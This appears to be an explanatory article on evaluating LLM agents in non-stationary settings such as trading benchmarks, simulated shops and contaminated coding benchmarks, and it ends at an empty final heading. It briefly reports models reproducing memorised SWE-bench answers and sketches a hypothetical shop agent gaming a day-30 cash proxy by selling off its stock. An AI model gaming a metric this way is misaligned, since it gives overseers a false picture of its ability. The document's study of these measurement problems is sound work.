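# Testing AI agents in changing environments: live markets, simulated economies and the limits of fixed benchmarks

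## What it means to test an agent in a changing environment

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal over many steps, receiving information and choosing an action at each one. The model only turns text into text. The software around it, called a harness, supplies data, tools and memory and determines which actions the model can take, such as ordering stock for a shop or moving money between shares. A test therefore measures the model and harness together, and changing either can change the result.

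Most tests of language models are fixed benchmarks, whose tasks, answers and scoring stay the same for every system and every date. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) describes one well-known programming benchmark, SWE-bench, as 2,294 problems taken from real fault reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, with a solution counted as correct if it passes the software project's own tests. A model tested in March and one tested in October face identical problems, so anyone can compare their scores directly.

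A test can involve many steps without its environment changing independently of the agent. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) points out that tests of web-browsing agents involve sequences of actions, but each action has a predictable result because the program behind the website determines it. In a market, prices move whether or not the agent does anything. In LiveTradeBench, language models manage portfolios of US shares and of contracts on Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. At each step, the agent receives its current holdings, the latest prices and recent news, and answers with the percentage of its money to put in each asset.

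Suppose such an agent has put half of 1,000 dollars into Nvidia shares and kept the rest in cash, and the share price falls by 10% overnight. The portfolio is now worth 950 dollars, including 450 in shares. To keep half the portfolio in Nvidia, as before, the agent must buy another 25 dollars' worth of shares. Whether it should do so may depend on news that has come out since the day before.

### Rules that carry a date

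The usual mathematical model of step-by-step decisions is the Markov decision process. It has states s (the situations an agent can be in), actions a, a rule P(s′ | s, a) for the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a rule r(s, a) for the reward. *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2019) lists as an explicit assumption that these two rules do not vary over time. A non-stationary environment is one where the assumption fails, so that both rules need a time index t:

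Pₜ(s′ | s, a) and rₜ(s, a)

Lecarpentier and Rachelson (2019) define the non-stationary process this way in *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes, a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that, as a result, the best action in the same state may change over time.

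For example, a shop might buy cold drinks at 1 dollar a can. In July it can sell 60 cans a day at 2 dollars or 40 at 3 dollars, for a daily profit of 60 or 80 dollars, so 3 dollars is the better price. In November it can sell 30 a day at 2 dollars or 10 at 3 dollars, for a daily profit of 30 or 20 dollars, so 2 dollars is better, even though the shelf and the till may look exactly as they did in July. If testers scored the November decision against July's answers, they would count the better price as a mistake. A fair measure has to change with the conditions, as dynamic regret does. Dynamic regret is the gap between what an agent earned and what the best action at each moment would have earned.

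An environment can fluctuate while its rules stay the same. If July sales swing between 50 and 70 cans around a steady average of 60, the environment is stationary and the swings are chance. The same is true of a share price that rises and falls with constant odds. The environment becomes non-stationary when the odds shift. A period in which they stay roughly constant, such as a rising market, is called a regime. A few slow days in the shop could be bad luck or the start of a new regime, and neither the agent nor the person grading it can tell which from those days alone.

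Lecarpentier and Rachelson raise the objection that a changing environment can always be made stationary again by adding the date to the state. A full shelf in November then becomes a separate state with its own rules. This works well for a shop with ten years of records, because Novembers recur. For a market it is formally correct but not much help, because each date comes only once and the agent never meets the same state twice. Lecarpentier and Rachelson therefore assume a limit on how much the expected rewards and transition probabilities can change per unit of time, so that what the agent learned yesterday is still partly useful today. A sudden break, such as a bank failure or a new law, can exceed any limit low enough to be useful.

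### Outside change and reactive change

Outside change happens whatever the tested agent does, as when cold weather halves the demand for drinks or company news moves a share price. Reactive change comes from the agent itself or from rivals responding to it. For example, the agent's shop charges 3 dollars, and the shop next door starts selling at 2.50. A test built on recorded data can reproduce the weather, but it can't show how the neighbour would have responded to a price the shop never charged.

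LiveTradeBench contains only outside change. Its agents do paper trading, which means trading at real prices with imaginary money, so their orders never reach the market. Yu and colleagues justify this by noting that they chose heavily traded assets, whose prices one agent's orders would barely affect. The assumption looks safe for Nvidia shares but is weaker for betting contracts. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Market Is the Reward* that prediction markets remain thin (few people stand ready to trade) on all but prominent questions. Yu and colleagues picked popular contracts, which reduces the problem, but a test with a small imaginary stake provides little evidence of how a large real one would affect the price.

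Chen and colleagues argue that a market is non-stationary because its other participants learn too. They cite Lopez-Lira and Tang, who found that GPT-4, an early OpenAI model, could predict share returns from company news, and that this predictability declined as more people adopted language models. Many users trading on the same pattern competed it away, even though any one of them alone might have had no effect.

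Chen and colleagues conclude that a trading return depends on both the agent and the market, though people usually credit the agent alone. In their simulation, agents running on two Anthropic models, the stronger Claude Sonnet and the weaker Claude Haiku, traded for clients in a small artificial market. When the market paid its information supplier only for new evidence, Sonnet's clients earned 12.5 units more per episode than Haiku's, give or take 2.6. When it paid for every report, including repeats, the gap was 2.9, give or take 3.9, which is hard to distinguish from zero. The sample was only six simulated worlds, but the gap between the same two models appeared to depend heavily on the payment rule, which makes it hard to treat a trading score as a property of the model.

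### Replay, live test and simulated economy

There are three main ways to test an agent in a changing environment. A replay feeds it recorded history step by step; in finance this is called a backtest. A live test has it act on events as they happen, so the right answer doesn't exist yet when it decides. A simulated economy is a program that generates customers, suppliers, prices and events for the agent to deal with.

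| Kind of test | Realism | Repeatability | Cost | Risk of leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Real events, but the past cannot respond to the agent | High: every agent gets the same history | Low: months of history take hours to run | High: the model may already know what happened |
| Live test | Real events as they occur; reactive change only if the agent's orders are real | None: each period happens once | Weeks or months of waiting, with data and model use throughout | Low: the outcome does not exist yet |
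| Simulated economy | Only as good as the program; can include reactive change | High: the same seed gives the same random events | High to build and check, moderate to run | Low for outcomes; agents can still learn the program's habits |

Replays are convenient, but they need care because they can give the agent information from after the moment of decision. Any route by which this happens is called a look-ahead leak. A carelessly prepared data file can cause one, and so can the model's own training if it included newspapers from the months being replayed. The training example is a case of contamination, which means that the training data contains test material or knowledge of its outcome.

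The seed in the table is a number that fixes the random choices in a run. Two agents given the same seed can face the same sequence of weather and the same unreliable supplier. A fresh seed gives the tester a world that nobody has seen. Even when the world is repeated exactly, the same agent may get a different result, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and this can change the agent's decisions.

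Yu and colleagues favour the live test as the most faithful of the three. They criticise backtests for leaks and for results that generalise poorly across regimes, and they consider market simulators useful mainly for studying behaviour, since the simulated trading need not match real market dynamics. Their preference is unsurprising, since they had built a live test themselves, but it is well founded on realism and leaks. However, their criteria for comparing trading benchmarks omit repeatability. If an agent does well in a live test in October, nobody can recreate that month's market to check whether it would do well again. A tester who wants to know why an agent failed may learn more from a crude simulation that can be rerun with the same seed.

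### Scores from finance

The result of a live trading test or replay is usually a sum of money. This is a poor score on its own, because an agent can reach the same sum through steady judgment or one reckless bet. Investors have long had the same problem when judging human fund managers, and testers of AI agents have adopted their remedies.

The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate (roughly what a safe deposit would have paid), divided by the variability of returns. Suppose two agents both beat the risk-free rate by an average of 2% a month over four months. The first agent's monthly returns above that rate are 1, 3, 1 and 3%, each 1 point from the average, so its Sharpe ratio is 2 divided by 1, or 2. The second agent's are -8, 12, -8 and 12%, each 10 points from the average, so its ratio is 0.2. Analysts often convert a monthly ratio into a yearly one by multiplying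 it by the square root of 12, about 3.5, so two published ratios are comparable only if they are stated for the same interval, such as a month or a year. The ratio counts sudden gains as variability, as well as sudden losses.

Maximum drawdown is the largest fall from a peak to a later low, as a percentage of the peak. A portfolio that goes from 100 to 120, then to 90, then to 130 has gained 30%, and its maximum drawdown is 25%, the fall from 120 to 90. Unlike the Sharpe ratio, maximum drawdown depends on the order of returns. Two bad months in a row produce a larger drawdown than the same two months with a good one in between.

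Factor exposure is the part of a return that comes from holding the market or a common type of share, such as shares in small companies. Alpha is the rest of the return. Suppose the market rises by 10%, an agent's portfolio rises by 16%, and the risk-free rate is zero. If the agent's shares typically move one and a half times as much as the market, 15 of the 16 points come from factor exposure and 1 point is alpha, even though the agent beat the market by 6 points. If the market had fallen by 10% instead, the same exposure and alpha would have produced a 14% loss.

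This decomposition matters a great deal in a short test, because a bold agent can rank first in a rising market with no alpha. LiveTradeBench does not let its agents sell short (bet on a falling price), so in its share portfolio only cash fully protects them from a general fall in prices. Alpha is also harder to measure in practice than the arithmetic above suggests. Analysts have to estimate the figure of one and a half from past returns, and it shifts whenever the agent changes its holdings. What they report as alpha over a few weeks also contains luck as well as skill.

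### Goodhart's law

Any of these scores can lose its meaning once people start working to raise it. The best-known statement of this problem comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to control inflation by setting targets for the quantity of money. Money can be counted in several ways, and each country tended to choose the measure with the most stable past relationship to national income. By 1975, as the British economist Charles Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018), many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures that central banks had chosen as targets. The oil shock and property boom of the time would have disturbed the figures anyway, but they do not as easily explain why the chosen measures fared worst.

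Britain adopted a new monetary policy in 1971, and Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, described operating it as troublesome. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he remarked that a pattern found in past figures tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". By his own account he meant this as a joke, and he had only limited observations to support it. The more familiar wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about audits of British universities in *‘Improving ratings’* (Strathern, 1997): "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The adage describes a tendency, and later writers have distinguished several variants by how the link between measure and goal breaks.

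Lucas made a related and more rigorous argument about economic models in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). He argued that their equations reflect how people decided under past policies, and that people decide differently when the policy changes. Behaviour estimated under one policy therefore may not hold under another, however well the model has forecast so far.

Two terms help in applying Goodhart's law to tests. A proxy is a quantity that someone measures in place of the thing they care about. *Goodhart's Law and Monetary Policy*, a page from CLUCERF, a forecasting centre at California Lutheran University, explains that central banks' decisions affect prices only after long and variable delays, so the banks need proxies. Optimisation pressure is the effort that people or a training algorithm put into raising the proxy.

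Landgrebe and Smith write that a benchmark score is a valid proxy for ability only as long as it correlates with the ability the benchmark is supposed to detect. Developers can weaken that correlation by training on public data that contain the test items, reporting results selectively or tuning a model to the test. Landgrebe and Smith also hold that human-level general AI is impossible, but their point about measurement does not depend on that claim.

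The shop's owner wants a sound business, and the proxy for that might be the cash in the till on day 30. An agent under strong pressure to raise that figure would stop reordering in the last week and sell off the remaining stock. Changing the weather and the rivals in every run would not prevent this, because the trick depends on the scoring rule and the closing date, which stay the same.

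## Why fixed tests misjudge agents in changing environments

Goodhart's law applies to both fixed and changing tests, but fixed benchmarks have four other faults when the agent has to work in a changing environment. The answers may be in the model's training data, the score is an average over one frozen set of conditions, early mistakes have no later consequences, and the test doesn't reward the agent for noticing a change. A test can have one of these faults without the others, and each needs a different fix.

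### Answers in the training data

The programming benchmark SWE-bench is the best-documented case. In 2024 OpenAI asked software engineers to review 1,699 SWE-bench problems and kept 500 as a cleaner set, SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure in announcements of new models. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this set in February 2026 because of an audit described in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026).

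The auditors took 138 problems, 27.6% of the set, that an earlier OpenAI model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team checked any flaw they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited problems. In 35.5%, the automatic tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One test looks for a function called get_annotation, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description, so a working repair that uses another name fails. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

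The auditors chose problems that a strong model kept failing, so the 59.4% flaw rate is not an estimate for the whole set. Still, about 82 of the 500 problems are flawed, so a model with no inside knowledge would struggle to score much above 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%.

Some models had prior knowledge of the test problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting called edit_only, which the description did not ask for, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning included roughly which release of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then had another model, GPT-5, question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix, or exact details of the problem description, for some problems. Because GPT-5 had been given the answers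 and could have revealed them, OpenAI used another model to check for leaks and reviewed the most serious cases by hand.

The audit shows that the models had seen at least some of the problems, which makes their scores hard to interpret, but it provides no way to correct them. Moving to another benchmark does not solve the problem either. Landgrebe and Smith report that leading models scored about 23% on SWE-bench Pro, a successor that includes private code, at its release, while comparable models scored more than 70% on SWE-bench Verified. They caution that the new problems were also longer and harder, so the gap reflects both difficulty and contamination. They also cite a review of 55 studies that found no consistently reliable way to detect contamination.

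An agent that remembers a repair from SWE-bench can reuse it because the benchmark's old code never changes. But remembering what sold well last November may mislead an agent deciding what to sell this November. Contamination can therefore raise an agent's score on a fixed benchmark without helping it in a changing environment, and may even harm it there.

### One frozen set of conditions

Suppose that a benchmark contained no leaked answers at all. Its score would still be an average over a particular collection of problems. Landgrebe and Smith write this average as

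R̂ = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where n is the number of problems, xᵢ is a problem, yᵢ its correct answer, f(xᵢ) the model's answer and ℓ the penalty for the difference between the two. The average is a good guide to later performance only if later problems come from the same distribution, meaning the same mix of situations with the same correct answers. A larger test makes the average more precise but does nothing to secure that condition. Ten thousand July days would still give the drinks shop the wrong price for November.

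A small example shows how this can reverse a ranking. Two agents trade for 100 days, each following one of two rules at a time. Rule A earns 1 a day until day 50 and loses 1 a day afterwards. Rule B does the opposite. The first agent always follows A. The second also starts with A but pays 0.05 a day to monitor whether A still works, and needs ten days after a change to switch to B.

| Agent | 100 days in the first regime | 100 days with the change after day 50 |
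|---|---|---|
| Always follows A | 100 | 0 |
| Monitors and switches | 95 | 75 |

In the first regime, monitoring only costs money. Over both regimes, the second agent earns 50, loses 10 before it switches, earns 40 under rule B and pays 5 for monitoring, for a net gain of 75. Someone who expected such a change would choose the wrong agent if they relied on a test drawn only from the first regime.

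Which agent does better depends on when and how often conditions change. If rule A fails with 12 days left, the agent that ignores the change still finishes ahead, 76 to 75. If a change at the halfway point happens in fewer than one in 16 such periods, the agent that ignores it also does better on average. A benchmark drawn from one regime doesn't show when or how often conditions change, so any correct choice of agent based on it is luck.

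Dynamic regret puts a number on what the agent lost by not adapting. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, compare the agent with a "dynamic oracle", which takes the best action every day. If μₜ* is the oracle's expected reward on day t and μₜ is the real agent's, the regret over T days is

Σ (μₜ* − μₜ), summed from t = 1 to T.

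The oracle earns 100 in both columns of the table, so the agent that always follows A has a regret of 0 in the stable test and 100 across the change. The monitoring agent's regrets are 5 and 25.

How well an agent appears to do depends heavily on what it is compared with. Researchers often measure regret against the best single action in hindsight. A and B each earn 0 in total if followed both before and after the change, so by that standard the agent that never adapted did as well as possible. *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2013) gives an example in which the ideal setting of a control is 0 for the first half of the period and 1 for the second. The best fixed setting is one half, which is not the ideal setting on any day.

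Agents on real computers show similar reversals. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models on tasks done by typing commands. They took a solution known to work, identified something it relied on, such as permission to write to a certain folder, and changed the computer so that this no longer held. They kept the instructions and marking the same and did not tell the agent about the change. On one collection of 140 tasks, GPT-5.4-mini solved 94.5% of the originals and 61.9% of the altered versions, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 89.4% and 74.2%. GPT-5.4-mini therefore went from about five points ahead to about twelve points behind.

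The same two models swapped ranks on a second collection, Terminal-Bench 2, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash led on a third both before and after the changes. Scores fell by an average of 16 to 31 points, depending on the collection. These drops probably exaggerate the effect of ordinary software changes, because Singh and colleagues kept only changes that broke the known solution. That selection is less likely to explain the reversals, since both models faced the same changes.

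Finance had this problem long before anyone tested language-model agents. A backtest is a fixed test, since every trading program gets the same stretch of market history. *All that glitters is not gold* (Wiecki, Campbell et al., 2016) compared the backtests of 888 trading algorithms with their results on later data and found that the backtests barely predicted those results. There are at least three possible explanations: the market may have changed, the developers may have adjusted their algorithms until they fitted the old data, or the good backtests may have been lucky. The weak correlation alone is not enough to determine which explanation is right, but under any of them, an investor who chose among the algorithms by their backtests would have gained little from doing so.

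### Mistakes without a later cost

On a fixed benchmark such as SWE-bench, an early error can spoil the rest of a long task, but it doesn't affect the next task, which starts fresh. An agent running a shop has to live with the results of its earlier decisions. If it spends 900 of its 1,000 dollars on cold drinks in October, it has 100 dollars left for everything it needs in November.

Resetting an agent's money before each round can make a ruinous strategy look profitable. Landgrebe and Smith borrow a gamble from Peters in which each round multiplies the player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average multiplier is 1.05, a gain of 5% a round. Suppose a tester gives an agent a fresh 100 dollars for each of 20 rounds, and the agent wins ten and loses ten. It gains 50 dollars on each win and loses 40 dollars on each loss, for a total profit of 100 dollars. If the agent instead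 carries its money from one round to the next, the same results turn its first 100 dollars into about 35, whatever order they come in.

The odds in this gamble never change, so the fault exists in stationary environments too. A changing environment makes it more serious, because the agent loses money while it works out what has changed and then has less left to invest under the new conditions. Simple dynamic regret does not capture this effect, because Besbes and colleagues assume that each day's available rewards are independent of the agent's earlier actions, so even an agent with heavy losses has the same opportunities as the oracle. A test can measure the effect by scoring the money the agent has left at the end, provided that the tester never adds any.

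### Nothing to gain from noticing

In the 100-day example, the monitoring agent loses 5 points in the stable test because it checks for changes that never happen. A developer who uses that test to choose between versions of an agent will therefore pick the one that never checks. Many rounds of this selection could produce agents that perform very well in familiar conditions but don't check whether those conditions have changed.

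How much an agent can gain by checking depends on how much the environment changes. Besbes and colleagues measure this by taking the largest change in any action's expected reward from each day to the next and adding up these daily figures. They assume that the total stays below a limit V, which they call the variation budget:

Σ maxₖ |μₜᵏ − μₜ₊₁ᵏ| ≤ V

Here μₜᵏ is the expected reward of action k on day t. In the example, both rules change by 2 overnight and stay constant otherwise, so the total is 2. A steady drift of 0.02 a day would also total about 2 over 100 days. The budget limits only the amount of change, so it allows both sudden jumps and slow decline.

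Besbes and colleagues then prove that, for any agent choosing among K actions, some pattern of change within the budget V produces a regret of at least C(KV)^(1/3)T^(2/3), where T is the length of the test, C is a constant and rewards are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. They also construct a method whose regret grows at almost exactly this rate. If the budget stays the same while the test becomes eight times as long, the bound quadruples, so the loss per day halves. If V grows in proportion to T, as it does when conditions keep changing at the same pace, the loss per day never shrinks to zero. An agent's poor score in a fast-changing market may therefore be close to the best that any agent could guarantee.

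It is hard for an agent to decide how much of the past to use. If it relies only on the last few days, it is easily misled by chance, while relying on the last few months averages out the chance but may teach it rules that no longer apply. The right compromise depends on how quickly things change, which a trading agent does not know. *On Adaptivity in Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization With Bandit Feedback* (2022) shows for a related problem that an algorithm's shortfall against the best choices can be held to the same growth rate whether or not the algorithm knows the total amount of change in advance.

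Language models do not use these algorithms, so testers have to measure how well they cope with change. In *AdaExploreBench*, Wang, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models a series of decisions in settings such as finance and healthcare. A hidden rule determined which measurements mattered and in which direction, and the agent could try out its own cases before each scored batch. Partway through, the rule changed without warning. A new measurement replaced one of the relevant ones, and the effect of another reversed. On a scale where random choices score 0 and perfect ones 100, the best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 67.3 and GPT-6 Sol scored 61.9.

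When Wang and colleagues removed the change, scores rose by 6.2 points on average and by 14.7 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The average with the change was about 37, so most of the shortfall came from difficulty working out even a stable rule. The weakest models gained less than a point, presumably because they had learned too little for the change to affect their scores much.

More checking did not reliably help. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash tried an average of 113 cases and scored 52.9, well below Gemini 3.8 Flash, which tried 88. The four best models ranked in the same order by score as by how accurately they identified what had changed. Singh and colleagues found a similar weakness when they tested agents on altered computers. The agents often met clear signs of the change but did not work out the cause, and some repeated a failed approach and then gave up. Telling them what had changed recovered a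 substantial part of the lost performance. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents that verified more worked more efficiently but sometimes completed fewer tasks.

### What a constant score can mean

*TraderBench* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats a trading score that hardly changes across market conditions as a sign that an agent is not adapting, although such an agent might be expected to score badly when conditions change. The benchmark combines finance questions with simulated cryptocurrency trading based on historical prices. Agents traded on the original prices and on three altered versions, which added random noise, misleading trends, or false signals aimed at common trading strategies. The trading score, out of 100, combined total return, the Sharpe ratio, the share of winning trades and maximum drawdown.

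Yuan and colleagues report in their abstract that 8 of 13 models scored about 33 with less than one point of variation between conditions, which they take as evidence of fixed strategies. Their detailed results show that the eight scores varied by 0.8 to 1.8 points, and that the 13 models include one counted twice, with and without extended thinking (writing out longer reasoning before answering). The eight scores still changed little between conditions, and models from several different companies ended up at almost the same level. That would be unlikely if all of them were trading actively, so it is plausible that they mostly traded little.

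A flat score alone does not prove that an agent is failing to adapt, however. Its score can stay steady because it adjusts to each change or because it trades too little to be affected. Gemini 3 Pro scored between 45.8 and 47.2 in the four conditions, a range no wider than that of several supposedly inactive models, yet Yuan and colleagues describe it as an active trader with a stable strategy. The alterations may also have left the best strategy unchanged, so there was no need to adapt. A varying score does not prove adaptation either. Gemma 3 27B fell from 62.7 on the original prices to 34.2 on the noisy ones, which looks more like being misled by the noise than adapting to it.

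To find out whether an agent adapted, a tester would need to check whether its trades changed when the signals did. It would also help to know what an agent that did nothing would have scored and what the best possible strategy would have earned in each condition. Small differences in the scores mean little with six cryptocurrency tasks and a single run per model.

Extended thinking raised one model, Qwen3-32B, from 14.4 to 40.5 on questions that required looking up financial information, but added only 0.3 points to its score for trading cryptocurrency and took 0.1 off its score for trading options (contracts to buy or sell at an agreed price). Yuan and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning does little for trading, but this evidence is weak because Qwen3-32B was one of the eight models with flat scores. If it hardly traded with or without extended thinking, its scores show little about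 how the feature would affect a model that did trade.

Of the 12 models, Gemma 3 27B scored lowest on looking up information and highest on cryptocurrency trading, while Grok 4.1 Fast came first on information and scored 33.2 on trading. In live tests, chat rankings were also weakly linked to trading results. These results don't show which of the two scores better measures ability, but someone buying a trading agent would learn little from the information questions alone.

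### The case for fixed tests

Fixed benchmarks are still useful, and the alternatives take longer to run. Yuan and colleagues point out that LiveTradeBench, the live test described earlier, needs 50 days for each round of evaluation, whereas they gave each model at most six hours. A developer who changes an agent's instructions every week cannot wait 50 days to learn whether the latest change helped.

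Scores on a fixed test also depend much less on chance than trading returns do. If a model solves 80% of 500 independent problems, the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points. If an agent's portfolio typically moves by 1% a day, chance alone will shift its 50-day return by about 7 points. Even with fixed answers, marking can be inconsistent. When Yuan and colleagues had three language models mark the same written responses about financial information, the scores ranged from 49.4 to 78.2. The trading scores, which came from a formula, varied by only 0.3 points.

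Because the problems stay the same, other people can also inspect them. OpenAI, for example, could send 138 problems back to engineers and discover which tests were wrong. But fixed problems also make overfitting easy, because developers can submit version after version until one happens to do well.

The strongest argument for repeatable tests is that they let a tester change one thing at a time. Singh and colleagues could attribute the lost points to the altered computer because the instructions and marking were identical. Wang and colleagues could run their decisions with and without the hidden change. Such comparisons aren't possible in a live market. Both studies used a fixed set of tasks but rewarded agents for recognising that conditions had changed, so a test can stay the same for every agent and still contain a changing environment.

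Such a test cannot include a change that nobody planned. Wang and colleagues tell the agent in advance which four kinds of rule are possible, and the new rule is always the same kind as the old one. Singh and colleagues keep only the changes that GPT-5.5 overcame at least once. There is no guarantee that a real bank failure or new law will be of a kind the agent knows about, or that the agent can overcome it. A tester who wants to include such an event must use one from the past or wait for the next.

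## Replaying past markets without revealing the future

A tester who replays a past event already has the full record, and later parts of it can reach the agent in several ways. One of the most thorough attempts to prevent this is rta-bench-1, a replay of US share trading. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) describes how it works and reports 91 runs by six language models.

### One decision, step by step

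The replay covers three periods with very different conditions: 2020, when share prices crashed early in the COVID pandemic and then recovered; 2022, when they fell as interest rates rose; and January 2 to November 11, 2026, when they mostly rose. Each period has a fixed set of files containing daily share prices for 56 large US companies and news headlines with their publication times.

The agent decides what to do after every fifth market close. The harness builds a prompt from information available before that close, including the state of the market, the agent's holdings, each share's recent price movements and up to three headlines per company from the last 72 hours. The model returns a list of orders. The agent starts with 100,000 imaginary dollars, can hold at most ten stocks and cannot sell short.

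Orders are filled at the next trading day's opening price, not at the closing price the agent has just seen. Each order costs 0.05% of its value, plus a tenth of the overnight change in price and an allowance for the order's effect on the market. If a share closes at 100 dollars and opens at 101, a 10,000-dollar purchase costs about 15 dollars, before the allowance for market effect.

At the end of the period, the software calculates the return, Sharpe ratio, maximum drawdown, factor exposure and alpha. It also stores all the model's replies, so anyone can run them through the same market and check that they lead to the published score. Wang did this for all 91 runs and reproduced every recorded trade.

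### News that arrives too early

Companies often publish their results after the New York market closes at 16:00. A replay that matches news to prices by calendar date will pair a 16:05 headline with that day's closing price, so an agent can trade at that price using news published five minutes after the close.

Wang measured the effect with a rule that buys a share for one day after a headline reporting that the company beat estimates or raised its outlook, and sells it short after a miss or a cut. The rule earned 32.0 basis points (hundredths of a percent) per trade on the 2026 data when headlines were joined by date and trades ran from one close to the next. It lost 6.7 basis points per trade when headlines were released at their publication times and trades started at the next open. The difference came mainly from 178 headlines published after the close. Trades on these headlines earned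 103.0 basis points each in the first version and lost 8.3 in the second.

These two versions differ in both the trading price and the timing of the news. Wang separately gave two models the evening's headlines early but still filled their orders at the next open. Over 18 pairs of runs, their returns were 1.4 percentage points lower than with correctly timed news (95% interval for the difference, -4.4 to +1.9). The early news brought no measurable benefit, presumably because the opening price already reflected it. Wang also measured these agents' decisions from the earlier close. Even then, decisions in stocks with evening news gained only 0.53% relative to the market over five days, which could easily be chance.

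The leak therefore helped a rule designed around earnings news much more clearly than it helped the language models. It is still a problem for testers, because an agent that was better at using news would also gain more from it.

In rta-bench-1, the agent can use a headline only if it was published before the market close at which the agent decides. When the publication time is uncertain, the benchmark assumes the later time, so a headline with a date but no time becomes available at the end of that day.

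### Randomising the future

Wang tests whether the software follows its strict rules about time by changing later market data and checking whether anything the agent saw earlier changes too. The test takes a finished run, picks a cut day and replaces every later price and headline with a random one. It then feeds the model's recorded replies through the altered market and compares everything the harness showed the agent up to the cut with the original. Any difference means that information from after the cut had reached the agent. The test is repeated for three cut days and requires no calls to the model.

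To test the check, Wang planted four kinds of leak in each of 12 recorded runs. One kind joined news by calendar date, and another put the next day's returns in the prompt. With cuts 30%, 55% and 80% of the way through each period, the check caught 36 of the 48 leaks. The 12 it missed were all in the 2026 runs.

The cuts had fallen on days when the agent made no decision. If an agent decides on days 5, 10 and 15, and the harness wrongly includes each evening's headlines in the prompt, a cut on day 12 won't reveal the error, because the day 10 prompt contains only headlines from before the cut and stays the same. A cut on day 10 randomizes that evening's headlines, so the prompt changes and the error shows. After Wang moved the cuts to decision days, the check caught all 48 leaks and raised no false alarms on the unaltered software.

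Checking the prompts is worthwhile because every statistical test of the returns can miss a leak. But the check relies on the recorded times, so it would probably miss a headline that the news supplier had stamped too early. It also can't detect knowledge of the future in the model or in the choice of stocks, since neither changes when the later data are randomised.

### What the model remembers

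Keeping future data out of the prompt does not remove what a model learned about the period in training. Wang gave GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, only the names of shares and 20-day windows in 2022 and asked how the prices had moved. The rank correlation between its guesses and the real moves was 0.69, where 1 means the two orders are identical and 0 means no relation. The model got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction.

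The correlation was 0.25 for windows after the model's training cutoff, the date its training data end. The 95% interval was -0.05 to 0.55, so this may have been chance. The models differed in how much they had memorized. The correlation for 2022 was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.24 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.06 for Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta. A ranking based on 2022 would therefore compare models that had memorized different amounts about what happened next.

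One defence is to hide what the agent is trading. In a named run, the agent sees real companies and dates. In a blind run, each company becomes a code such as S01, dates become day numbers and every price series starts at 100. The software also masks the names of companies, well-known executives and products in the headlines. Comparing the two runs shows how much the agent's results depend on seeing the real identities.

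Over 43 pairs, the named runs earned 1.3 percentage points more on average, but they also took more market risk. Their beta, the amount a portfolio typically moves for each 1% move in the market, was 0.21 higher. With names visible, the agents mostly held more stock, and there was no sign that they chose better stocks. Names also didn't improve GPT-5.6 Luna's forecasts when Wang asked it to predict price moves from the same data with and without them. The model could recall the moves when asked about them but apparently didn't use that memory when forecasting.

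The agents did not trade as if they knew how the 2020 crash would end, though that knowledge would have been especially valuable. On average, they had 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak on February 19, 14% at its low on March 23 and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery. They may still have recognised the crash, since few other periods look like it and a blind run may not fully disguise it.

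Other agents might still use what their models remember. Wang cites Li, Zeng and colleagues, who found that some financial agents' backtest returns vanished after their models' knowledge cutoffs. An agent could also make more use of its memory if it had a different prompt or if its model reasoned for longer about which period it was in. Wang therefore lists scores separately for periods that a model's training data may cover.

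### Today's companies in yesterday's market

The list of stocks can also reveal the future. If eight of ten companies gain 10% over a period and the other two go bankrupt, someone who invested equally in all ten would lose 12%. A replay built later from only the surviving companies would show the same strategy gaining 10%. This survivorship bias also occurs when a replay uses today's largest companies, because that list leaves out companies that shrank as well as those that disappeared.

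For all three periods, rta-bench-1 uses the same list of 56 companies that are large today. An equal investment in each of them would have returned 40.1% in 2020, while SPY, a fund that follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies, returned 17.2%. In 2026, when the list was up to date, the same portfolio returned 11.4% and SPY returned 12.1%. Wang attributes the 2020 gap to the list containing companies that stayed large, though some of it could come from giving every company equal weight.

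This bias can make ordinary choices look skilled. Twenty trading days after the agents' trades, the stocks they bought had beaten SPY by an average of 1.01%, but the stocks they sold had also beaten it, by 0.94%. Wang therefore also compares each decision with random choices from the same list, sector and day. Those choices benefit from the same hindsight, so the comparison largely cancels it out.

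A more complete remedy is to use the list of companies as it stood at the time, including those that later failed. How much this matters depends on what the tester wants to claim. *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* (2026), a review of trading backtests, notes that studying a fixed set of assets chosen before the test period requires different evidence from claiming that a strategy works in a market whose members change.

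### Splitting the days at random

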